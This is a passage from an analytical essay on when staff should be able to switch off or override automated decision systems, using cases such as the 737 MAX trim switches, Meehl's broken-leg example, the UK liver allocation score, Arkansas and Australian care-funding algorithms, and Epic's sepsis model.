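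### Why functions end up joined

Shared components are the most obvious cause. The 737 has one trim motor, so cutting its power stops every function that uses it. The designers of the 737 NG still made partial disablement possible by running separate lines to the motor for automatic and manual commands.

Functions that share an input are harder to separate. The false sensor reading on the Ethiopian flight triggered MCAS, set off the stall warning on the captain's side, distorted that side's airspeed and altitude displays, and gave the autopilot a false minimum speed to aim for. A switch for MCAS alone would not have corrected the other errors. One commenter asked the FAA to let a captain display the first officer's data when the captain's own was faulty, and the FAA replied that this fell outside the unsafe condition its order addressed. Office systems can have the same weakness. If the clinic's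 triage and booking software both read a corrupted patient file, switching off booking leaves triage still using that file.

Separate switches also cost money, because somebody has to explain them. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes a US House of Representatives report, which found that Boeing played down the fact that MCAS was a new system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. Before the first crash, the pilots' manual did not include MCAS. A switch for MCAS would have needed a label and a checklist, which would have meant explaining what MCAS was. The wish to save on training plausibly discouraged finer controls, but this is only a guess.

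Cutting staff can have a larger effect, because it removes the people who would do the work if the software were switched off. In the Spanish breast screening study, recalls rose only for conventional mammograms, so a screening service might reasonably want to switch the software off for those alone. Suppose these were half its examinations, the software had cut the workload by the study's 63.6% in both halves, and the service had reduced its radiologists' hours to match. Switching the software off for conventional mammograms would then require about 87% more reading time than the service had kept, so it couldn't do this even if the software allowed it.

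Suppliers can also tie functions together through the way they package a product. Boeing meant every 737 MAX to have an alert telling pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The software it received made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Ethiopian Airlines had not, so its crew got no alert, although the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the conditions for one were met. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. This was a software error, whereas many contracts bundle functions on purpose, but the customer's position is similar because an airline that wanted the alert had to have the gauge.

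Evaluation can also lead users to treat a system as all-or-nothing when it produces one figure for the whole product. The main result of the Swedish MASAI trial was a single comparison of interval cancer rates, with and without software that both assigned readers and helped them spot cancers. That comparison does not show how much of the result a hospital would keep if it used the software only to help spot cancers. The cautious choice is to adopt the whole product as tested.

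Sometimes the people in charge want a system without exceptions so that it treats everyone alike. Congress had a similar motive for the US federal sentencing guidelines, which are written rules rather than software. It wanted similar offenders to receive similar sentences, and the guidelines bound judges, with limited exceptions, from 1987 until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Exceptions are a serious concern because a power to suspend a rule for some people is also a power to favour them. But the same software can be less accurate for some groups than for others. In the worked example with 1,000 cases, the system got 1% of group A's cases wrong and 40% of group C's, so switching it off for group C would make the two groups' treatment more equal.

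### The case for a single switch

Pilots can use a switch that turns everything off without first diagnosing the fault. If a 737's stabiliser moves by itself, the cause might be the autopilot, a stuck thumb switch or a wiring fault, and the pilots may have only seconds to act. Flipping both cutout switches works in all three cases. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former commercial pilot, told Baker and Gates that a pilot pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force can't troubleshoot and needs an instinctive response. The FAA reasoned similarly when commenters suggested that pilots should switch control from one flight computer to the other after a sensor fault, answering that this would probably increase pilots' workload and might demand unreasonably fast reactions.

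Partial switches also have to be tested both separately and together. Ten independent on-off switches can be set in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Testing one configuration a day would take nearly three years, and a software update could mean starting again. The problem is worse for trained models, which, like the retrained model of Okati and colleagues, may do badly when the division of cases changes.

However, a designer doesn't have to allow all 1,024 settings. If staff may switch off only one function at a time, there are 11 configurations to test: everything on, and each of the ten functions off by itself. Even if staff may combine switches freely, six well-chosen configurations are enough to test every pair of switches in all four of its on-off combinations. Those six tests may be enough for a clinic's booking software, but they would be a poor basis for certifying an aircraft because they could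 miss a fault that appears only when three switches are in particular positions.

Confusion is a harder problem to solve than testing. Extra modes give people more to keep track of, especially if the automation can change mode without an instruction. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, examined mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. In a well-known example, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The same dial set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the crew had most likely meant to descend at 3.3 degrees but had instead selected 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper.

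There are signs of similar trouble on the Ethiopian flight. The faulty sensor data had left the automatic throttle without valid commands, and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the crew received no explicit alert. The only sign was a display that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". This may be partly why the engines stayed near take-off power, although the crew could have pulled the throttles back by hand. The captain also asked about the trim more than a minute after the crew had switched off the electric trim. The captain may have been asking about the hand wheel, or may have lost track. If the captain had lost track, even a switch that turns everything off can leave people unsure what is running.

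A single switch is therefore the better design when people must act within seconds, can't tell which part has failed, and have a fallback that works without any of the automation. Partial switches make more sense when the faulty part is easy to identify and staff have hours or days to act. Partial switches also need a clear display of what is off and someone to do the work the software has stopped doing. The clinic's rule about children easily meets these conditions. The receptionist can see each patient's age on the form, so nobody has to diagnose a fault in a hurry.

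The MAX is a harder case. Its pilots had seconds to act, which favours a single switch. But MCAS had moved the stabiliser so far that, at that speed, the crew could not bring it back by hand, so the fault had also disabled their fallback. If a fault can do that, the emergency switch should leave people a way to undo it, which on the MAX meant the thumb switches. One switch for all automatic trim would have left those working, and would have been no harder to find or flip than one for all electric trim. The pilots would still have needed the switch for all electric trim as well, in case the motor jammed or a thumb switch failed.

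## Where do decision rules go wrong on cases a person would judge differently?

Extra switches require money, testing and attention, so they are worth having only if people can recognise cases that the software gets wrong. Sometimes they can, because they know a fact the software doesn't receive. In other cases, the software is designed to target something slightly different from what matters, sorts people into groups too broad to fit them, or is used on patients unlike those its developers tested it on.

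### Missing information: the broken leg

In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about whether group statistics could justify a prediction about one person. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Paul Meehl quoted this objection in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and examined whether a clinician's judgement or a fixed formula predicted better in practice. The formula did at least as well in all but one of about 20 studies comparing the two. Meehl scored the exception for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie. In several of the studies, the clinicians had all the data used in the formula as well as other information.

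Meehl allowed for exceptions, and the best known is the broken leg. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data used to build it may not include any.

The broken leg is unusually good private information because anyone can check it, and no study is needed to know that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go to the cinema. The clinic's nurse who hears a patient slurring his words has nearly as good information, because slurred speech is a well-known sign of a stroke.

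But Meehl also warned that people find exceptions like the broken leg far too often. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make more wrong changes than right ones. To see how easily this happens, suppose the formula gives a 90% chance of a cinema visit on each of 1,000 evenings, and a friend overrules it on 50 of them. On two of those evenings the professor has a broken leg. On the other 48 the friend has noticed a cold, a bad mood or a pile of marking, none of which makes any difference. The professor goes to the cinema anyway on about 43 of the 48 evenings and stays at home on five, so the friend has corrected seven predictions, including the two for the broken leg, and spoiled about 43.

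A relevant fact may still be too weak to change a prediction. If a cold lowers the chance that the professor will go from 90% to 70%, the best prediction is still that he will go. When both kinds of error are equally bad, a fact justifies overriding a yes-or-no prediction only if it pushes the chance below 50%. In triage, missing a stroke is much worse than moving a patient up unnecessarily, so a nurse can reasonably move a patient up if she thinks there is a 10% chance of a stroke.

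Adding the missing fact to the form works for common facts, such as pregnancy, but works badly for rare ones. There are too many rare facts to list, and nobody can estimate from past cases how much weight to give something that has happened only once.

### A different target: the UK liver score

A decision rule can take account of all the relevant facts and still serve a goal that the person would not have chosen. The UK's transplant service used to offer livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by geographic zone, and clinicians at each centre chose the patient according to estimated need. On 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this arrangement for donors who had died by brain death. The scheme offers most of these livers to a named patient, chosen by a calculated Transplant Benefit Score.

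Statisticians built the score from two models of survival, using the UK's registry of patients and transplants. One model predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the other how long the patient will survive after a transplant. The score is the difference between them over the next five years:

benefit = expected years alive with the transplant − expected years alive without it

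Each term counts only the next five years, so neither can be more than five. In an invented example, a 30-year-old can expect to live for 4.7 of the next five years with the transplant and 3.6 without it, a benefit of 1.1 years. A 62-year-old can expect 4.3 with it and 2.6 without, a benefit of 1.7 years, and so gets the liver. If the transplant would give the younger patient another 35 years of life and the older one another 12, a surgeon who thinks about whole lifetimes would probably choose the younger patient, and might do so while agreeing with all the score's predictions.

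After the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients. Death rates became more equal across the age range, and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting. In the first two years, survival after transplantation did not get worse. By those measures the scheme did what its designers wanted, and older patients could fairly say it ended a disadvantage they had under the old system. There is also a practical case for a short horizon, because a prediction of survival over 30 years would be far less certain than one over five.

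The score has also had more ordinary faults, such as implausible predictions. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, argued that patients and clinicians need to be able to see how such an algorithm reaches its decisions. Better data or a better model can correct an implausible prediction, which is a mistake even by the score's own standard, but cannot show whether five years is the right period to count.

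Clinicians kept some discretion because livers from donors declared dead after their hearts stopped go through a separate process. They regained more during the first wave of COVID-19. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 72 month monitoring report*, the service and the chair of its Liver Advisory Group agreed on 27 March 2020 that a centre receiving an offer should consider the liver for any of its patients, not just the named one. Named-patient offering resumed on 9 July. The UK therefore partially disabled its liver algorithm for about 15 weeks and relied on centres' judgement, as it had two years earlier.

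The service later updated the estimates behind the score, on 4 October 2022. Its report describes a problem with one of the factors, whether the patient is in hospital. The service is also sponsoring a three-year study of how patients' social and demographic characteristics affect their chances of joining the list, receiving an offer and doing well afterwards (Health Research Authority, *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK*).

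### Categories that are too coarse: home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress, eat and take their medicines at home. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. For about 17 years, a state nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help to give. From January 2016 the nurse still asked the questions, 286 of them, but an algorithm set the hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes how it worked. The algorithm put each person in one of 23 tiers, each tier had a fixed number of weekly hours between six and 81, and nurses could not move anyone to another tier. (Australia later took similar discretion away from the staff who assess people for aged care.)

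A fixed number of hours for a tier can be right on average but wrong for most of the people in it. If people in one tier need between 22 and 42 hours of help a week and the tier provides 32, the state may spend about the right amount in total, but someone who needs 42 hours gets ten too few and someone who needs 22 gets ten too many. The nurse who saw the person at home could often tell whether they needed more or less than the tier provided, and until 2016 could adjust their hours.

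Some of the limits were blunter still. Most people could get fewer than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine or intravenous feeding, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The old programmes had allowed up to 48 hours for older people and 56 for younger ones. Seven people who sued the state had these changes in their weekly hours:

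| Main conditions | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Heart failure, kidney disease, lung disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Incomplete tetraplegia | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Amputated leg, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

The woman whose hours fell from 40 to 19 testified that she went without food because she could not prepare meals, and that she had to stay in soiled clothes.

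These seven were among the worst affected. By May 2016 the change had cut hours for 47% of the people in the programme and raised them for 43%. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the organisation that represented the plaintiffs, puts the first group at about 4,000 people and criticises the state for not saying how large the cuts or increases were. It also says the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it based each tier's hours, which would mean that nobody could check whether the hours were right even on average.

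The algorithm had other faults besides its coarse tiers. The Markup reported in 2020 that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Two of the seven plaintiffs had cerebral palsy, so a coding error may partly explain their cuts. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* reports that the algorithm also reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". That failure seems to come from a badly designed question rather than a coarse tier.

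The state said that nurses' discretion had been open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although recipients pointed to a lack of evidence for this. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a University of Michigan extract from a press report, includes an argument by Brant Fries, one of the system's designers, that the algorithm gives officials a way, backed by studies, to share out limited care. But Fries also recommended giving people some room to adjust its results and phasing in the changes for those already receiving care, and said that Arkansas had not listened.

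The courts dealt mainly with how the state had introduced and explained the system. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the state to restore the hours of Ethel Jacobs, a bed-ridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, from 35 to 46 until it explained the cut in writing (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts*, 2016). In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. It agreed that they were suffering irreparable harm and would probably succeed in showing that the state had given inadequate notice, because the official notice had not mentioned the algorithm.

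In May 2018 a state judge ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the state from using the formula. The department had no fallback, and said it could no longer enrol people or carry out regular assessments. It asked the federal government whether it could award hours without the algorithm, and an official replied that the department could not let nurses use their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

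The department then brought the same method back under an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed that finding in 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the state had adopted a new rule and the judge had lifted the ban. The system that replaced the algorithm led to more lawsuits. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients* (2022) reports that three people won a federal appeal after the new system ended or cut their care, which had been 30 to 33 hours a week. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a suit over such cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

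### Outside the validated range: Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital.

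Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. The AUC is the chance that a patient who goes on to develop sepsis has a higher score than a patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, according to HealthDay (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so in every 1,000 stays the model would have flagged about 180 patients, of whom 23 had sepsis, and missed another 47 who had it.

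One reason is that hospitals differ. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. But differences between hospitals don't fully explain the model's poor performance. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little use to doctors. The model also used clues that doctors had already supplied, such as orders for antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients had received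 tests or treatment.

Those results are now mostly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

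Local differences remained large even though all four health systems had retrained the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. With alerts set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that time, so doctors had to recognise those cases without the model.

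Performance varies within a hospital system too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to doctors. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with similar results could reasonably switch on alerts in the emergency department and leave them off in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely.

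The model's measured accuracy also depends on which scores researchers count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and in many studies researchers judge it by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 by that method and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The lower figure better reflects the situation of a nurse who must decide what to do now based on the one score on the screen.

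### The hard stop on a dangerous drug pair

A medically sound rule can also do harm in cases its designers expected to be rare. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned doctors who ordered the two together, but some doctors kept doing so. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial of a near hard stop for this combination at two hospitals. This is the trial whose treatment delays came up in the review of prescribing alerts.

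Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a study in which nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners either got the new alert or continued with the phone calls. The alert blocked the order with a message that the combination was completely prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Prescribers could override it by calling the pharmacist or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. They used the on-screen option for only seven alerts.

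The alerts had a large effect on prescribing. Prescribers went ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the other group, they did so on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

Four patients in the alert group did not get the treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The ethics board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it. The board stopped the trial early, although Penn Medicine said none of the four patients came to harm.

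The four patients were among only 52 whom the group's alerts concerned. The trial did not count the bleeds that the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The board may therefore have stopped an alert that did more good than harm. The trial does show that a way round a block can still fail patients, because a busy prescriber has to notice that the case is an exception and then make the call.

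### When the person is the one who is wrong

When an experienced person disagrees with a rule, there is good reason not to assume that the rule is wrong. According to Pollock's summary in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote in the preface to a later edition of his 1954 book that no more than 5% of 136 studies had found clinicians' predictions more accurate than a formula's. Those studies mostly compared people with formulas rather than measuring what happens when people override them.

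In Arkansas, the algorithm cut care hours for 47% of people and raised them for 43%. These figures measure how often it disagreed with the nurses, but not which was right. For the thousands who gained hours, either the nurses had given them too little care for years or the algorithm was giving them more than they needed, and the answer could differ from person to person. The testimony about missed meals and soiled clothes is convincing evidence of error because it doesn't depend on the old hours being correct.

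A doctor can be right in most disagreements with a model and still use it poorly. At the settings Wong and colleagues tested, a doctor who dismissed every sepsis alert would have been right about 74% to 87% of the time, but would have gained nothing from the model. To judge such a doctor, a hospital has to look at the patients whose alerts were correct and how the delay affected them.

A person may disagree with a rule's decision while accepting its predictions. A surgeon who would give a liver to a 30-year-old may accept that a 62-year-old would gain more from it over the next five years, and following up either patient would not show who should have received it. If surgeons object to the five-year horizon, letting each of them override the allocation score would make a patient's chances depend on who was on duty. It would be fairer to debate the horizon once, in public, and apply the result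 to everyone. The situation is different when a surgeon knows that a patient has developed an infection since the last blood test, because changing the horizon would not add that information to the score.

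## What happens when staff may not change the result?

In Arkansas, a nurse still asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to set the hours of care. Australia adopted a similar system nationwide on 1 November 2025, when it launched a new home care programme for older people. An assessor fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about what the person can do and what help they have. An algorithm converts the answers into a funding level, which the assessor must accept even if it looks badly wrong. Nobody has yet established how often the level is wrong, so the dispute has mostly been about whether a human should be able to change it.

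### How the answers become a level

The programme, Support at Home, has eight levels for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) also lists three short-term categories, including one for people with three months or less to live and one that mainly funds allied health services, such as physiotherapy, that help people stay independent.

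Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three steps in the calculation of an ongoing level:

1. The algorithm identifies what the person can and can't do (functional ability).
2. It considers how far the person's present help already meets the resulting needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help.

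For example, three women might all need help to shower and cook. The first lives with a daughter who does both for her, the second lives alone, and the third lives alone and is losing her memory. Step one treats the three women's difficulties alike. Step two separates the first woman from the others because her daughter already meets most of her needs. Step three could put the third woman above the second if memory loss counts as a compounding factor.

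The third step uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from past assessments. In an October 2025 email, a department official noted that the Aged Care Rules 2025, the regulations behind the programme, set out the first two steps but not these equations. Someone with the Rules and a completed questionnaire therefore could not reliably work out the level.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text boxes. Officials told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that the algorithm doesn't use these notes, although they help the assessor write a support plan, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* If the daughter has told the assessor that she is about to move away, and no question covers this, the assessor can write it down, but it remains private information in practice because it has no effect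 on the funding. The hearing was also told that about 24% of assessments take place by phone, where the assessor can't see the person or the home and so has less private information with which to correct a result.

A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category. The level determines how much help someone can get, and the priority affects how soon it starts. A man whose condition is getting worse quickly may have the right level and still wait too long because his priority is too low. Assessors are not allowed to change the priority either. This wait comes on top of the wait for the assessment itself. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), reports that the wait for an assessment outside hospitals averaged 53.5 days in October 2025, with about 113,150 people in the queue.

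### How the override disappeared

The department began making prototypes of the tool in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people, and these assessors could override the algorithm. A national trial followed in 2023. The Senate hearing was told that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When asked who had made the decision, an official said only that it was "made by government".

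Staff guidance continued to allow overrides for nearly a year and a half after that budget. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that a guide issued in May 2025 explicitly let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had override buttons. The manual that took effect on 1 November barred them from changing an ongoing level.

The two documents may simply reflect different laws, since the new Aged Care Act also took effect on 1 November. But when a journalist asked why the guidance had changed, the department didn't give this or any other reason. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* prints its reply, which denied using AI and said the manual followed the new legislation. (Whether the algorithm counts as AI makes little difference to an assessor who can't change its result.)

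The department's papers suggest that it settled the details late. On 14 October, officials circulated a summary of the legal position on overrides, and on 19 and 20 October they were still exchanging comments on example scenarios. The department planned to announce the new manual on 31 October, the day before the change. Providers and assessors told The Medical Republic's sister publication that they had heard about it only a few days beforehand. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

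### What assessors could still change

The October instructions did not remove the override completely. They limited it to certain kinds of care:

| What the assessor wants to do | Allowed from 1 November 2025? |
|---|---|
| Move someone from ongoing level 3 to level 4 | No |
| Depart from the ongoing level because the person is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | No, but the assessor may use culturally appropriate tests within the tool |
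| Recommend short-term restorative or end-of-life care | Yes |
| Recommend transition care, which is also short-term | Yes |
| Recommend residential care | Yes, if not also recommending ongoing home support |
| Correct a wrong answer | Yes, by a request within 42 days of the decision |

Assessors could therefore override the result on the kind of care, but not on the amount of ongoing care at home. An assessor who thought that level 3 was too low for a woman to manage at home could recommend a nursing home, but not level 4.

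The instructions blocked overrides, but the software still allowed them after asking the assessor for a reason, which makes it a soft stop. The department said it would monitor overrides regularly from 1 November and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. But these employers depend on the department for their work, under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, so they had good reason to discourage staff from using the override. Some managers in Poland's employment offices had discouraged overrides that the rules allowed, whereas in Australia this pressure reinforced the instructions.

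### Does the law require this?

Under the new Act, an assessment delegate checks the assessor's work and formally decides the person's level. The delegate must follow the criteria for each level in section 81-10 of the Rules. The department interprets that section as not allowing an ongoing level that differs from the algorithm's.

Senator Paul Scarr disputed this in March 2026, pointing out that section 81-10 does not mention overriding assessments (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*). He sits on the committee that examined the Rules, and said that nothing put before it had suggested such a ban.

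The department is probably right about the law. If an Act requires a decision to follow certain criteria, the criteria don't also have to forbid officials from ignoring them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that assessors have no legal authority to replace the result. Scarr's objection is stronger as a complaint about notice. A senator could read section 81-10 carefully without realising that it would end assessors' discretion, and could not see how the third step worked because the equations were not there.

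At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they were the decision-makers but couldn't change the decision. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that they check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. The delegate decides "to run the algorithm" and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, but can't change the funding that follows from those answers, even if the amount doesn't make sense.

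### What the trials tested

The department's main evidence for the algorithm is the national trial, which started in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. The department wanted to use the data to refine its classification system, and it hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review whether the data were good enough for that.

Taylor Fry checked the data for completeness, reliability and bias, but did not review the modelling. It mainly considered a system that would work alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and noted that a human might still make the final decision. It wrote that its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". It thought it prudent to run a classification system for a while before letting it affect funding, and understood that the department would first test the model substantially.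 The results were supposed to inform how much final responsibility a person would keep.

The review also found little data on some conditions. Fewer than 3% of people in the trial, or at most about 660, completed the tests for depression or for either type of incontinence. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. That explanation is reasonable, but there are still relatively few cases to show how those conditions affect someone's needs. Very few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important they were.

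Critics say there was no trial at all. Aged Care Guide reports evidence from Senate estimates (hearings where senators question officials about spending) that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 trial tested the questionnaire and supplied data for building the algorithm, but did not test the finished algorithm setting people's funding with no override.

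The department has also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. These could be more informative than the trial. Since the guidance at the end of that year still let assessors adjust results, the department may have records of how often they did so, in which direction and for what reasons. Such records would show where assessors and the algorithm disagreed most, though not which was right, and researchers could then follow up those cases. At the Senate hearing, officials couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

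Outside experts have also criticised the tool's components, which include 11 clinically validated tests that assessors use as needed. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each test has an error rate and that the errors compound. If every test were right 95% of the time, the errors were independent, and an assessor used all 11, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The chance of a wrong level would be lower, because most people don't take every test, and many errors would be too small to change the level or would offset each other. More seriously, the article says there are no studies of how well integrated assessments predict the services people use and how they fare. Without such studies, even a perfectly completed questionnaire might lead to the wrong level.

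### The case for a binding result

The department's best argument came from Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, who told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, the highest level of the old programme, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some places have older or sicker populations, but the difference in need would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

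Pugh also said that some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent money from the old packages. This is weaker evidence, since some people may have left money unspent because no carer was available or because they were saving it in case they got worse.

A binding algorithm gives the same level to everyone with the same answers, but two assessors can still record different answers about one person. The department told the Senate that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". Suppose a man can dress himself only on good days. One assessor records that he can dress, and the other that he can't. Their disagreement then affects his funding, where it is harder to notice than an override with a written reason.

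Consistency also matters because the money is limited. Suppose, with invented figures, that assessors raise 100 people's budgets by $10,000 a year each. That $1 million a year could have paid for 50 other people at $20,000 each. Assessors will be tempted to be generous because they meet the person who might get more but never the people who would go without.

That is a good reason to limit overrides, but a fairly poor reason to ban them. If assessors could lower levels as well as raise them, overrides might cost little or nothing overall, because reducing levels that are too high would free money for others. The government could also set aside a small part of the budget for exceptions and make assessors justify each claim on it. And a fixed budget is no reason to prioritize people by their answers on a form rather than by how much they need care.

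The National Aged Care Alliance, a coalition of 43 organisations, wrote before the launch that financial considerations within government had driven the new assessment process at least as much as a focus on the individual. That motive would not make the algorithm inaccurate, but it gives people reason to ask whether the department set the thresholds according to need or according to what it could afford. They can't tell without seeing how the levels are calculated.

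### Complaints and reviews

Older people who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to review it. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, by the opposition politician David Batt, cites department figures of 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly rate was about 14 times as high. That rise is too large to dismiss, though part of it may come from the launch of a new programme and the publicity around it.

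The outcomes are harder to interpret. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had finished 181 reviews, and 24 people had received a different decision, or about 13%. Aged Care Guide gives later figures for 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

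Reviewers changed the result in 59% of the 224 requests that ended in a decision either way, or 24% of all 541 requests. Opponents of the algorithm could quote the higher figure and supporters the lower one. Neither estimates how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, while some people with bad results are too ill or tired to ask.

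Using reviews to judge the algorithm is also a problem. If reviewers have to follow the same Rules, they can correct a level that rests on a wrong answer, but not one that is too low even though every answer is right. Changed decisions would then mostly reveal mistakes in filling in the questionnaire. An affirmed decision would mean that the department had applied the Rules correctly, but the person could still be without enough help with washing.

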